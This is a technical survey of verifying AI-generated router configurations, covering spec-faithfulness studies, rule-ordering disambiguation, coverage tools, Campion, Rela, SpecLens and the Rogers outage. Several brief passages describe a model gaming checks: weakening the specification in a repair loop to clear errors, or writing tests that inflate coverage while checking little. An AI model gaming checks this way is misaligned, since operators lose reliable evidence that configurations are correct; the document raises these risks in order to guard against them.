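A verifier catches a misreading in the configuration only if the specification doesn't contain the same error. If a model read "never announce A's routes to B" as "never announce B's routes to A" when writing both, it would probably configure R2 to tag B's routes and R1 to reject them. The verifier would report "holds", and A's routes would still leak to B.

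Let e be the probability that the configuration rests on a misreading, and c the probability that the specification then contains the same one. The probability that such a configuration exists and passes is

```
e × c
```

Suppose the model misreads 5% of requests. If someone else writes the specification and independently misreads 5% of them, at most one configuration in 400 is wrong and still passes the check. If the model derives both the configuration and the specification from a single reading, any misreading affects both, and one configuration in 20 is wrong and passes, the same as with no check for this kind of error.

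Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured a similar effect in C programs. They gave three models 903 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests, along with the task descriptions but no hint that the programs were faulty. Each model wrote a formal specification for each program. A faulty program should fail verification against a specification that is faithful to the task. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 faulty programs passed verification, compared with 69 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 83 for GPT-5.4 mini. According to an automatic classification, 27 of the 33 GPT-5.5 specifications that let faulty programs pass followed the program's error, and the other 6 were too weak to expose it.

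GPT-5.5's specifications rarely led to a successful proof for any program, so the figure of 33 out of 903 is less reassuring than it sounds. Only 25% of correct programs passed, compared with 4% of faulty ones. Among programs with branches but no loops, which are probably the closest to route maps, the figures were 59% and 7%. A pass is therefore decent evidence that a program is correct, but far from conclusive. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, so they might do better with it on.

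When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 revise its specifications after seeing the verifier's output, the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs peaked after the first revision and then fell. If the model in the repair loops described earlier is allowed to edit both the configuration and the specification, it can remove an error report by weakening the specification. It would be safer for the operator to approve the specification first and for the loop to change only the configuration.

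Another safeguard is to translate the specification back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model does this without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. One test request was to remove the front element of an array, but the formal version removed the last element. A model that had just read "front" might have missed the error because it expected the specification to match the request. The first model, which hadn't read the request, described the result as all elements except the last, and the second model spotted the difference.

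In tests, claimcheck caught 94.5% of 182 flawed program specifications, all of which had passed verification, and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. The two rates averaged 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for a single model that saw both texts and the same hints. When the second model also saw the formal text, the advantage shrank with stronger models, to within a point for the strongest. The flaws came from deliberate edits, and natural misreadings may be subtler.

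Translating back also lets a network operator read the result. An operator who asked for a rule about A's routes and gets back a sentence about B's routes can object without knowing any formal logic.

In *Config But Verify! ReGeNet*, a reasoning model did not benefit significantly from having a second copy of itself check its work, and the paper suggests using a different model or outside evidence instead. Hè (2026) uses outside evidence in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*. A language model writes formal rules about how a network behaves, and the system tests each rule against records and measurements from the network. The resulting rules agreed with behaviour held back for testing 97.4% of the time, compared with 41% without those tests. The same method can't check whether a rule matches what the operator wants, because measurements only show what the network does.

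### Requests that leave something open

Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, divide ambiguity within a request into missing values and unclear wording. A request to watch traffic on "the port serving our core switch uplink" is missing a value, because it doesn't name the port. As an example of unclear wording, an engineer used to Cisco might ask for "sticky" addresses on a Juniper switch, where the keyword is "persistent-learning".

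In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, to translate requests into commands for one type of Juniper switch. They tested it on 198 requests, most of them deliberately vague. It produced the exact reference command 20% of the time without extra context and 67% when given a template of the command. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but the study also tested ways to spot risky translations, which are more useful. The researchers ran each request 5 to 30 times and found that requests with more varied answers tended to have more errors, though the correlation was weak to moderate. The model's uncertainty about individual words also helped to locate the problem. Uncertainty about a port number suggests that the operator should supply one, while uncertainty about a keyword suggests rewording the request.

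*ClarifySTL* (2026) uses such disagreement to decide what to ask the user. It translates a requirement into a formal language several times, has a language model compare the translations, and asks only about the points where they differ. Neither method helps when the model makes the same wrong assumption every time, because then the answers agree.

### A correct rule in the wrong place

Some requests are clear on their own and become ambiguous only when the new rule is added to the existing configuration. Only the first matching rule applies, so the effect of a new rule depends on its position. *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) presents Clarify, a prototype that asks the operator to choose between the possible effects.

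Their example starts with a route map of three rules, simplified here:

```
rule 10   deny     routes that originate in AS 32
rule 20   deny     routes to certain prefixes starting with 1, 10 or 20
rule 30   permit   routes with local preference 300
          (deny everything else)
```

The operator wants a new rule that permits routes to 100.0.0.0/16 if they have a prefix length of at most 23 and carry the tag 300:3. The rule should also set their metric to 55. The metric is a number that a neighbouring network can use to choose between links to this one. GPT-4 writes the rule without seeing the existing route map.

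In a separate call, GPT-4 also writes a four-line specification from the same request. The operator reads the specification, and Batfish checks the rule against it. Because the same model writes both, it can misread the request the same way twice, and the operator's reading is the main protection against this. That reading is manageable for a single rule, but it takes attention. The earlier preprint, *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), leaves the length limit out of the printed request, even though the rule and the specification both include it. This is probably a slip in the paper, but an operator can just as easily leave a condition out of a real request.

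The new rule is now correct in isolation, but Clarify still has to place it in the route map. The position matters for a route to 100.0.0.0/16 that originates in AS 32, carries the tag 300:3 and has local preference 100. If the new rule is at the top, the router permits this route and sets its metric to 55, but if the new rule is at the bottom, rule 10 denies the route first. Clarify finds this route by using Batfish to compare the two versions of the route map, then shows the operator both outcomes and asks which one is right.

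The full algorithm has four steps:

1. List the existing rules that overlap with the new one, meaning that at least one route matches both.
2. Take the middle rule on this list and show the operator a route that the two rules would treat differently.
3. If the operator wants the new treatment, the new rule must go above the middle rule. Otherwise it must go below.
4. Repeat with the half of the list that remains.

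With n overlapping rules there are n + 1 positions that could differ in effect. Each answer rules out about half of them, so the operator faces at most

```
log2(n + 1) questions, rounded up
```

This is close to log2(n) for long lists. Seven overlapping rules need three questions, and 100 need seven.

In the example, rule 20 covers none of the new rule's prefixes, so only rules 10 and 30 overlap with it. That leaves three positions with different effects on routes that match the new rule:

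| Position of the new rule | Route from AS 32, local preference 100 | Route from elsewhere, local preference 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Above rule 10 | Permit, metric 55 | Permit, metric 55 |
| Between rules 10 and 30 | Deny | Permit, metric 55 |
| Below rule 30 | Deny | Permit, metric unchanged |

The prototype tries only the top and bottom positions. If an operator wants to deny the first route, it therefore uses the bottom position, and routes with local preference 300 keep their old metric, whether or not the operator wanted that. The full algorithm would also prompt the operator about those routes.

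### When the search can fail

The algorithm relies on three conditions. Let M(r) be the rule that handles route r before the change, M′(r) the rule that the operator wants to handle it afterwards, and S* the new rule:

```
1. For every route r, M′(r) is either M(r) or S*.
2. If M′(r) = S*, then r matches S*.
3. If r and q both match S*, and r should stay with its old rule
   while q should move to S*, then M(r) comes before M(q).
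```

The third condition ensures that a suitable position exists. The new rule has to go below every rule that should keep its routes and above every rule that should lose them. (The published formula also lets M(r) and M(q) be the same rule. This seems to be a mistake, because inserting one rule can't split the matching routes that a single old rule handles.)

The search assumes the third condition without testing it. Suppose the operator wants to permit the tagged routes from AS 32 but leave the metric alone on routes with local preference 300. The new rule would have to go above rule 10 and below rule 30, which is impossible because rule 10 is already above rule 30. If the first question is about rule 10, the operator chooses "permit" and the search puts the new rule at the top, without a question about rule 30. The search also applies each answer to every route that the old rule handles.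 An operator who would accept only some of the routes from AS 32 needs a narrower rule, not a different position for the same rule.

A series of insertions can fail even when a correct order exists, as Mondal and colleagues acknowledge. The ACL on R3 gives a simple case. It blocks remote logins to the customer and permits everything else. The operator first adds a rule that blocks web traffic from 198.51.100.0/24. Web traffic and remote logins use different ports, so this rule can go above or below the login rule with the same effect, and the tool might choose the top:

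```
deny     web traffic from 198.51.100.0/24     (new)
deny     remote logins to the customer
permit   everything
```

Next, the operator wants to exempt one computer, 198.51.100.7, from the web rule but not from the login rule. The exemption has to go above the web rule and below the login rule, but the web rule is already above the login rule, and Clarify can't move or edit existing rules. If the tool had put the web rule second, the exemption would fit between the two. Mondal and colleagues say that their algorithm still succeeds if all the new rules belong next to each other. This example meets that condition only if the tool places both rules as one block.

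### How common are overlaps?

Mondal and colleagues counted overlaps in a large cloud provider's wide-area network and on a university campus:

| Configurations | Number examined | With at least one overlap | What counts as an overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud ACLs | 237 | 69 (29%) | Two rules match the same packet but treat it differently |
| Cloud routing policies | 800 | 140 (17.5%) | Two rules match the same route, whatever they do with it |
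| Campus ACLs | 11,088 | 37.7% | As for cloud ACLs |
| Campus route maps | 169 | 2 (1.2%) | As for cloud routing policies |

Of the 69 cloud ACLs, 48 had more than 20 overlaps, and one had over 100. These figures cover only configurations that Batfish could parse.

The campus ACL figure includes many harmless cases. A list that permits one computer and then denies everyone else contains an overlap, but few engineers would be unsure how to order the two rules. Excluding pairs where one rule's packets are a subset of the other's reduces the share from 37.7% to 18.6%. The count for routing policies is an upper limit on real conflicts because it includes overlapping rules that do the same thing. However, cloud routers often apply several route maps in sequence, and a new rule can interact with any of them.

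All these figures describe overlaps between existing rules. Mondal and colleagues didn't measure the share of new requests that are ambiguous, which could be higher or lower.

In a test on an invented network, Clarify built 14 route maps on three routers and asked 17 questions. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt. The researchers call the work a toy demonstration and say it needs much more experience with real operators. An operator may not know why a colleague blocked AS 32 several years ago, and one wrong answer confines the rest of the search to the wrong half of the list. Evidence about users is scarce across the field. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* includes 28 studies that directly evaluate language models for running networks and IT systems, and none is mainly a long-term study of users.

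### Conflicts with standing policies

A new request can also conflict with a policy that the person making the request has never seen. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a standing policy that blocks a group called "dorms" and a new request that allows traffic for one computer. The two conflict if the computer belongs to that group, but a reader can't tell this from the two texts alone.

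NetInspector is an agent that looks for such conflicts before deployment. It has to look up at least one fact about the network before giving a verdict, for example a group's members, the path between two computers or the capacity of a link. The researchers tested it on 2,224 artificial cases, 437 of which contained a conflict:

| Model | Missed conflicts, simple prompt | Missed conflicts, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
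|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 19 | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 133 | 53 | 5 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 116 | 573 | 83 |

Looking up facts helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal. Gemini then missed more conflicts, but it had previously found many of them by raising hundreds of false alarms.

These counts are more reliable than the paper's headline claim that fine-tuned models miss 35–48% of conflicts. The detailed results give 57% for the fine-tuned model, and a later passage attributes the 35–48% range to older methods that don't use language models. The definition of a conflict is also debatable, because one rule reports a conflict when a group's guaranteed minimum and maximum add up to the link's capacity or more, even though a maximum doesn't reserve capacity.

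NetInspector reports when two policies conflict, but someone still has to decide which takes precedence. Like Clarify, it needs a written rule or policy to compare the request with, so it can't detect a requirement that nobody has mentioned.

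## How can an operator find out what a specification leaves out?

An operator can find many gaps in a specification by listing what the working network does, or by checking which configuration lines no test covers. Comparing a new configuration with the old one, or with a similar router's, reveals others. These methods all start from existing configurations, so they can't reveal a requirement that no existing network meets and nobody has written down.

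Beckett and Mahajan know of major outages at organisations that used verification heavily but whose specifications missed a critical part of the network.

### Configurations that pass for the wrong reason

In the three-router network, the operator can keep adding requirements to the no-transit policy, but at each step another bad configuration still passes:

| Specification | A configuration that passes | What the operator loses |
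|---|---|---|
| No transit between A and B | All three routers reject every route | All service |
| Also, both providers can reach the customer | R1 and R2 reject every route from the providers | The customer's replies |
| Also, the customer can reach the providers' own addresses | R1 and R2 accept only routes to those addresses | The rest of the internet |
| Also, the customer can reach every destination that A or B announces, with all links up | R2 rejects routes to destinations that A announces too | The backup path if A's link fails |
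| Also, destinations that both providers announce stay reachable if either provider's link fails | R3 sends everything it can through B, which charges more | Money |

The earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, a filter for private addresses in 10.0.0.0/16, has a similar problem, because both of these lines pass the check:

```
permit 10.0.0.0/16 ge 16      (exact)
permit 10.0.0.0/8  ge 8       (too broad)
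```

"Permit" here means that the list matches a route, which the rule using the list then rejects. The prefixes that cover all of 10.0.0.0/16 are 10.0.0.0/16 itself and the 16 shorter ones that contain it, down to 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every address. So 17 filters of this form pass, and 16 of them block more than the operator wanted.

An engineer who writes a filter by hand usually wants the network to work, so the specification doesn't need to rule out every absurd filter. A generator that revises its output until a check passes is more likely to produce a filter that meets the specification but blocks too much, because the check reports routes that leak through and not routes that are wrongly blocked. Suppose a filter should block the private range 10.0.0.0/16, but a language model's first version blocks only the lower half, 10.0.0.0/17. The verifier returns a leaked route from the other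 half, such as 10.0.128.0/24. Widening the filter to either /16 or /8 would make it pass, and no later counterexample would show that /8 is too wide.

A language model may still output /16, because that is the range in the request. A synthesizer's solver has no such tendency and could return any of the 17. For a language model, the risk is probably greatest on hard tasks, where each retry is another chance for a wrong draft to pass.

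### Mining the working network

A program can write much of the missing specification by listing what the current network does. Config2Spec, a tool by Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues, takes the network's configurations and a number k. It returns every reachability, isolation, waypoint and load-balancing policy that holds no matter which links fail, up to k at a time.

Checking every possible policy under every combination of failures would take too long, so Config2Spec uses two verifiers. Batfish simulates one combination of failures at a time, and Config2Spec discards every policy that the simulated network violates. Once simulation rules out few additional policies, Minesweeper checks the remaining ones against all the combinations at once.

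Birkner and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five routers and seven links in which at most one link fails. An ACL on router 5's link to router 2 blocks traffic for p1, a prefix behind router 1. Normally, router 5 sends its traffic for p1 over that link, and the ACL drops it. But if that link or the one between routers 1 and 2 fails, the traffic takes another path and avoids the ACL.

The mined specification has ten policies. It includes neither "router 5 can reach p1" nor "router 5 is isolated from p1", because neither holds in all eight cases. An operator who believed that the ACL always isolated router 5 from p1 could learn from the missing isolation policy that it doesn't.

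A mined specification also rules out trivial solutions, since a configuration that rejects every route would violate all of its reachability policies. However, its length makes it hard to review. Config2Spec took 32 seconds to find 3,962 policies that hold under any single link failure in Internet2, which had ten routers. At ten seconds per policy, a person would need 11 hours to read them.

Allowing for more failures shortens the list. The list averaged 17,908 policies with one failure, 703 with two and 7 with three on artificial configurations for a network of 158 routers. The shorter lists leave out policies that the operator may rely on when only one link is down.

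Mining a specification from a working network can't distinguish what the operator wants from what the network happens to do. One operator told researchers that short-term fixes for congestion or faulty hardware often stay in the configuration long after the responsible engineer has left. Config2Spec would list the effects of such a fix as policies, and removing the fix would then look like a fault. Cornetto's specifications also come from working networks, so checking repairs against them penalises some good ones.

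Config2Spec is also limited to its four kinds of policy. In the Internet2 test, it covered only destinations inside the network, with no outside networks connected, so the result couldn't include a no-transit policy. It would also miss the over-broad filter above, which affects only what the network announces to others.

### Finding the lines that no test touches

Software developers often measure which lines of a program their tests run. *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NetCov, which does this for router configurations. NetCov counts a line as covered if a test checks it directly, or if the line helped to produce a route or forwarding entry that a test checks.

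Suppose the only test of the three-router network checks that R3 has a route to 198.51.100.0/24, which A announces. NetCov starts from that entry in R3's table and works backwards. R3 got the route from R1 over their BGP session, and R1 accepted it from A under rule 10 of the route map FROM-A. NetCov marks the configuration lines responsible for each step as covered.

R2's route map towards B stays unmarked, which should remind the operator that no test checks transit. In the version with the planted leak, rule 20 of FROM-A also stays unmarked, because no route in the simulation has a prefix longer than /24. The operator would then have a reason to look at the rule that contains the mistake.

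On Internet2, three tests from earlier research covered 26.1% of the configuration lines that NetCov analyses. One of them checked that routers reject private addresses from outside. NetCov showed that this test exercised only one of five clauses in a shared filter, so the researchers added a test for the other four kinds of forbidden route. That test and two other new ones raised coverage to 43.0%. Another 27.9% of the lines could never take effect, for example because they defined a policy that no neighbour used.

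Testing every forwarding entry would have covered less than half of the configuration. Some of the remaining lines matter only after a failure or an unusual announcement.

*Test Coverage Metrics for the Network* (Xu, Beckett and colleagues, 2021) measures the coverage of forwarding rules instead. Its example is a data centre with two border routers, B1 and B2, either of which should be able to carry all outside traffic. The data centre passes all its tests, which check that the racks can reach each other and the outside, and that both border routers can reach the racks.

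But B2 has a leftover rule that discards packets for outside destinations, so it doesn't offer the other routers a route to the outside. All outgoing traffic therefore uses B1, and the data centre loses its outside connection if B1 fails. The researchers' tool, Yardstick, would show that the tests covered B1's rule for outside destinations but that no test packet had used B2's. A cruder measure, the share of routers that at least one test packet crosses, would have been 100%.

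In the first month that engineers used Yardstick on one of Microsoft Azure's networks, its reports led them to add two kinds of test, which covered 89% more forwarding rules and 17% more interfaces. This is evidence that the earlier tests had gaps. It is weaker evidence that closing them prevented outages, because the published results don't include how many faults the new tests found.

A covered line can still be wrong. Suppose a test checks that the network doesn't announce 10.0.5.0/24. The test exercises the filter for 10.0.0.0/8, which then counts as covered even though it is too broad. Coverage also can't reveal a missing line. If R3 is missing an ACL, a coverage tool has nothing to mark as untested.

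Coverage could also become a poor target if a language model writes the tests, because the model could raise the score with tests that touch many lines but check almost nothing about them.

### Comparing two routers

A second router can sometimes serve as the specification. Large networks often use routers from two manufacturers as backups for each other, and the two should treat routes and packets alike. Comparing their configuration files as text helps little, because the manufacturers' languages differ. Batfish's *Uncovering Configuration and Behavior Drift* notes that even within one language, a text comparison doesn't show how a difference affects the network.

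*Campion* (Tang, Kakarla and colleagues, 2021) compares the configurations of two routers part by part. For simple settings such as OSPF costs and static routes, it reports any difference in the values. For route maps and ACLs, it pairs each path through one router's rules with each path through the other's, then looks for routes or packets that would follow both paths in a pair but be treated differently.

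Two core routers at a university were supposed to reject the same routes. One difference between them was in this list:

```
Cisco:     ip prefix-list NETS permit 10.9.0.0/16 le 32
Juniper:   prefix-list NETS { 10.9.0.0/16; }
```

The Cisco line matches 10.9.0.0/16 and all longer prefixes inside it, while the Juniper line matches only the /16 itself, so the Juniper router would accept a route to 10.9.1.0/24 that the Cisco router rejects. The Cisco router also rejected routes tagged with either of two communities, while the Juniper router rejected only routes tagged with both. GPT-4 confused "and" with "or" in the same way in its no-transit filter. The router errors had gone unnoticed for nearly three years.

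A large cloud provider used Campion to check more than 30 router replacements, for which engineers had translated the old configurations by hand. Campion found four errors. One, a wrong local preference on a router that distributes routes to others, would have caused a severe outage. Each comparison took less than five seconds, and nobody had to write a list of properties.

A person still has to interpret the result. The university's operators agreed that the difference in the prefix lists was an error, but weren't sure which router was right. Two static routes existed on only one router because an operator had added them as a workaround. The Cisco router also lacked the line that sends communities to some neighbours. That omission causes a leak in the three-router network, but it was harmless here because the core routers didn't set any communities. Campion also doesn't report an error that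 both routers share.

The same comparison would also help check a language model's edit, with the old and new versions of one file taking the place of the two routers. Campion shows the full range of prefixes that the two versions treat differently, instead of a single example. An engineer who had asked for a filter on 10.0.0.0/16 would see that the new version rejects routes across 10.0.0.0/8.

### Specifying only the change

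Most changes are supposed to alter something, so the old network can't serve as the specification without some exceptions. Checking only the properties that the change concerns isn't enough either, because the change may also affect seemingly unrelated ones (Zhang, 2022).

Suppose an engineer wants to move all traffic from one link to another before maintenance. An ordinary specification would have to list all the traffic on the old link and require it to use the new one. It would also have to give the exact path of all other traffic to ensure none of it moves. *Relational Network Verification*, by Xu, Yuan and colleagues, reports around a million traffic classes with distinct paths on Alibaba's backbone.

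Their language, Rela, lets the engineer describe the intended change and require everything else to stay the same. In the three-router network, suppose traffic that enters at R1 and leaves at R3 should go through R2. In a slightly simplified notation, the specification is:

```
spec move   := { R1 R3 : replace(R1 R3, R1 R2 R3); }
spec rest   := { .* : preserve; }
spec change := move >> rest
```

In the line for *move*, the part before the colon selects paths, and the part after it specifies what should happen to them. The pattern `.*` matches any path. The symbol `>>` means that *rest* applies to every path that *move* doesn't cover.

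A simulator computes the paths before and after the change. Rela applies the specification to the old paths and compares the result with the new ones:

```
missing     =  expected paths − actual new paths
unexpected  =  actual new paths − expected paths
```

If traffic from R1 still goes directly to R3, Rela reports a violation of *move*. If traffic from R2 to R3 now takes a detour through R1, Rela reports a violation of *rest*, even if the engineer didn't know about that traffic in advance.

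Writing even a short specification can expose a choice that the request left open. Suppose the request is "Move the traffic to the new path," and the new path runs through four groups of three routers, giving 3⁴, or 81, possible paths. The request could mean *replace*, which requires all 81 paths to appear in the new network, or *any*, which accepts any of them.

Xu and colleagues replayed the Alibaba change that had taken engineers four attempts over three weeks. For the first attempt, Rela reported 15 cases of traffic that should have moved but hadn't. It also reported 17 unexpected changes, which turned out to be harmless side effects or errors in the simulator, so the researchers added them to the specification as allowed changes.

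In the second attempt, Rela found 15 violations involving traffic that was supposed to move and 24 involving traffic that wasn't. With this report, the engineers could have fixed both problems at once and avoided the third attempt.

The researchers then wrote specifications for all the high-risk changes, dozens in total, that a committee of experts had reviewed over about seven months.

| Measure | Result |
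|---|---|
| Changes whose intended effect on forwarding Rela could fully express | 97% |
| Changes that needed fewer than 10 basic rules | 93% |
| Changes that needed only the rule "nothing changes" | 50% |
| Changes that Rela checked within 20 minutes | 80% |

The changes in the third row modified something internal, such as community tags, and were not meant to affect traffic. They were still risky, and some would have changed forwarding in ways that could have caused an outage.

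These results show that short specifications are usually possible, but not that busy engineers would write them correctly. The researchers worked out each specification from the change ticket, and the counts exclude any rules needed for harmless side effects. They also lacked the original network states, so they used one recent state for every speed test. Walker (2024), one of Rela's developers, reports that a large cloud provider was using Rela to validate all complex changes by October 2024.

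Rela compares paths in one environment at a time. If a change keeps every current path but removes the backup through B, the rule "nothing changes" still holds. To catch this, the engineer would have to repeat the comparison with A's link down. Rela also treats the old network as correct wherever the specification doesn't mention a change, so existing faults there pass the check.

About a quarter of the changes also had aims that Rela doesn't cover, such as particular route attributes. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (2026) describes a newer language that can also specify how the network should modify packets in transit.

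### Requirements that aren't in the network

Each method can reveal different omissions:

| Missing from the specification | Mining | Coverage | Campion | Rela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing traffic that a change should leave alone | Yes, within its four kinds of policy | No | Yes, if the edited rules are in the comparison | Yes |
| A backup path | Yes, for the failures it covers | Often, as untested lines | Yes, if the edited rules are in the comparison | Only if the engineer simulates the failure |
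| A limit on how much an export filter may block | No | No, once a test touches the filter | Yes, as a range of routes that the two versions treat differently | No |
| A rule that the network has always lacked | No | No | Only if the other router has it | No |

Mining and Rela both need a working network to start from. An operator building a new network can use coverage, and perhaps Campion if a similar router exists elsewhere.

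The last row of the table is the hardest to address. Some missing rules are ordinary technical requirements that an experienced engineer might notice. Others depend on facts that no router stores, such as B's higher prices than A's or the customer's contractual right to two independent paths. If a law requires certain traffic to stay within a country, the current paths may comply only by chance, and a mining tool can't distinguish that from a deliberate choice. It also can't determine whose traffic should have the lowest priority when a link is full.

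Somebody who knows the contracts, the law or the company's priorities has to supply these requirements. The tools can help by turning a vague question into specific ones. Few people would read 3,962 mined policies, but if a proposed change breaks 12 of them, the operator can ask the right colleagues whether each of the 12 matters. The operator can then add the answers to the specification and record the reason for each, because the reasons can stop being true. If B cuts its price below A's, the operator may want a different configuration even though no router or link has changed.

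## Does verification replace human review or change what people review?

Verification mostly changes what people review. A verifier is better than an unaided reader at checking syntax and tracing effects across devices. People still have to decide whether the operator wants those effects and when to install the change, and they remain responsible for the result. The best direct evidence is a 23-person study in which explanations derived from a verifier made reviewers more accurate. The study didn't test whether the verifier alone would have done better.

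### What a reviewer does

| Reviewer's task | What a verifier contributes | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Check the syntax | Does it better | Lines that the tool doesn't support |
| Trace effects across devices | Does it better, within its model and the environments it covers | Choosing the environments |
| Judge the fit with intent | Helps, by reporting differences and counterexamples | Deciding whether each effect is wanted |
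| Judge timing and risk | Helps a little, by listing the affected traffic | Almost all of it |
| Take responsibility | Nothing | All of it |

The timing and risk of a change depend on facts outside the configuration files. An edit that is acceptable on a Sunday morning can be reckless on the last shopping day before Christmas. Another team may also be changing the same routers that night, or the only engineer who understands an old firewall may be on holiday.

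Software can at least record who is responsible for a change, though the record doesn't show that the person understood it. Meta (2026) gives each of its AI agents its own credentials, and the agent's requests carry a signed token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. This lets Meta limit what each agent may modify and distinguish an agent's actions from an engineer's in its logs.

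### A tool that explains a passing configuration

SpecLens, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a configuration that has already passed verification. For each line, and each field within a line, it determines what must stay true for the verified property to hold.

Suppose the property is that a router can reach 10.1.0.0/16, and the router learns this route from a neighbour through a filter containing this line:

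```
ip prefix-list CUSTOMER seq 10 permit 10.0.0.0/8 ge 8
```

SpecLens would attach three conditions to the line. The action must be "permit", the prefix must cover all of 10.1.0.0/16, and the number after "ge" (the shortest prefix length that matches) must be at most 16. A reviewer can then see that narrowing the line to 10.1.0.0/16 is safe and that changing it to 10.2.0.0/16 isn't. The next line in the filter, for 192.168.0.0/16, gets no conditions because the route has already matched.

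To find these conditions, SpecLens first uses Batfish to simulate the network and record the route that each router selects. It then analyses one router at a time, building a formula from the neighbours' export rules, the router's import rules and the way the router picks its best route. The formula treats the field as an unknown and requires the router to select the same route, with the same attributes, as in the simulation. An SMT solver simplifies the formula, and the result is the condition on that field.

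If C is the configuration, P the property and ψ(h) the condition at place h, then for any new value g:

```
if g satisfies ψ(h), then C with g at h satisfies P
```

An edit can violate the condition without breaking the property, because SpecLens also preserves the current routes. For example, an edit might make the router drop its current route and use a backup through another neighbour. The destination would stay reachable, but the edit would violate the condition.

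The guarantee also covers only one edit at a time. Consider this filter, adapted from an example in the paper:

```
permit 10.0.0.0/8 le 32
permit 10.1.0.0/16
```

Either line alone lets the route through, so one can be changed safely if the other stays the same, but changing both could block the route. SpecLens warns users who edit several places on one router and computes a joint condition for those places.

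The conditions describe the routes in one simulated environment, so a configuration line that matters only after a link fails can appear safe to change. A reviewer could delete a backup route without violating any condition.

The main practical benefit is probably that reviewers have less to read. For a typical destination, only about 1,600 of the nearly 90,000 places in the Internet2 configuration (1.8%) have any condition. SpecLens computed these conditions in ten minutes, whereas a version that used one formula for the whole network exceeded its four-hour limit.

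### What the user study found

Zhang and colleagues recruited 15 professional operators, with 1.5 to 11 years of experience, and 8 graduate students in networking. In each task, participants saw a configuration, the properties it had to keep and three candidate edits, and had to select the edits that preserved those properties. Each participant did one easy and one hard task with SpecLens, and one of each without it. They could also use any of their usual tools, including AI assistants.

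Accuracy was 52% higher with SpecLens, and participants took 23% less time. The accuracy figure is a relative gain, so a person who scored 1.5 points out of 3 without the tool would score about 2.3 with it. The evidence is much stronger for some tasks than for others:

| Task | Lines of configuration | p-value for accuracy | p-value for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 117 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 2 (easy) | 117 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
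| 3 (hard) | 289 | 0.0068 | 0.17 |
| 4 (hard) | 289 | 0.0046 | 0.029 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, accuracy improved significantly only on the two harder tasks, and time only on the last one. The time result is weak because, with four comparisons, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one p-value that low even if the tool made no difference.

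With SpecLens, accuracy rose 164% for students and 39% for operators. The gains differed mainly because operators were more accurate than students without the tool. Operators spent 1.4 times as long as students reviewing configurations with SpecLens. Several operators told the researchers that they wanted to understand a configuration fully before making a critical change.

Without SpecLens, many errors came from long prefix lists, where participants had to work out which entry an address would match. A mistake there led to wrong conclusions about everything that followed. Software does this kind of tracing well, and real configurations are far longer than 289 lines, so Zhang and colleagues expect larger benefits in practice, though a real network would also have more conditions to read.

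Participants gave SpecLens an average of 62 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, below the common benchmark of 68. Sixteen of the 23 said they would like to use it frequently, but 12 expected to need technical support. Some operators also worried about its limited coverage of vendors' syntax.

### When reviewers rely on the tool

Some participants judged edits from the conditions without reading the full configuration. Others formed their own view first, went back to the configuration when the tool's result differed, and often found a dependency they had missed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people did each, or how the two groups scored.

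Relying on the tool made sense in the study because the question was whether an edit preserved the stated properties, and the study's conditions nearly gave the answer. On a real network, relying on the tool fails if the specification is incomplete or the tool's model is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found the second problem while building SpecLens. They compared March 2021 versions of Batfish and Minesweeper and found several disagreements. In one, Minesweeper kept a route's existing tags where "set community" should have erased them. It would therefore have missed the labelling rule that erases 100:1 in the three-router network, and a reviewer who trusted the result would have approved a leak. They corrected the error, but they found it by comparing the two tools, and someone using only one of them would have had no warning.

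An AI assistant misled one of the professional operators, who had asked it to explain a line in a route map. The assistant correctly described what the line did locally but didn't mention that another part of the configuration depended on it, and the operator approved an unsafe edit. Seven participants used AI assistants, which sometimes gave wrong answers. The answers became correct when participants included the SpecLens conditions in their questions, but only two people did this, on three tasks in total.

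These observations show that over-reliance can happen, but not how often, because the study had no tasks in which SpecLens was wrong or the stated properties were incomplete. No group received only a "holds" or "fails" verdict, so the study can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the answer itself.

It also did not test a verifier working without a person. On these tasks, a verifier could have checked each edited configuration against the stated properties, and it might have outscored everyone. A fair test of whether people add anything would compare people alone, the verifier alone and both together, and would include edits that satisfy the specification but that the operator would reject.

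### How Rogers rated a dangerous change as low risk

Human review can fail before anyone looks at a configuration change. On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, home internet and business services nationwide for about 26 hours. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, many of whom couldn't call emergency services. This account comes from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecommunications regulator commissioned.

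During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, Rogers engineers deleted a filter from the distribution routers, partly to tidy the configuration. These routers connect customers' networks to the core, and the filter had limited which BGP routes they passed into OSPF. Without it, they sent the core routers far more routes than the core could process. The core routers had no limit on the number of routes they would accept, and they crashed within minutes.

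Rogers had originally rated the whole upgrade as high risk. Its rating algorithm lowered the risk to medium and then to low as each phase succeeded. At that level, the change didn't need extra scrutiny, approval from more senior staff or a laboratory test. Rogers's audit process for configuration changes also failed to flag the deletion.

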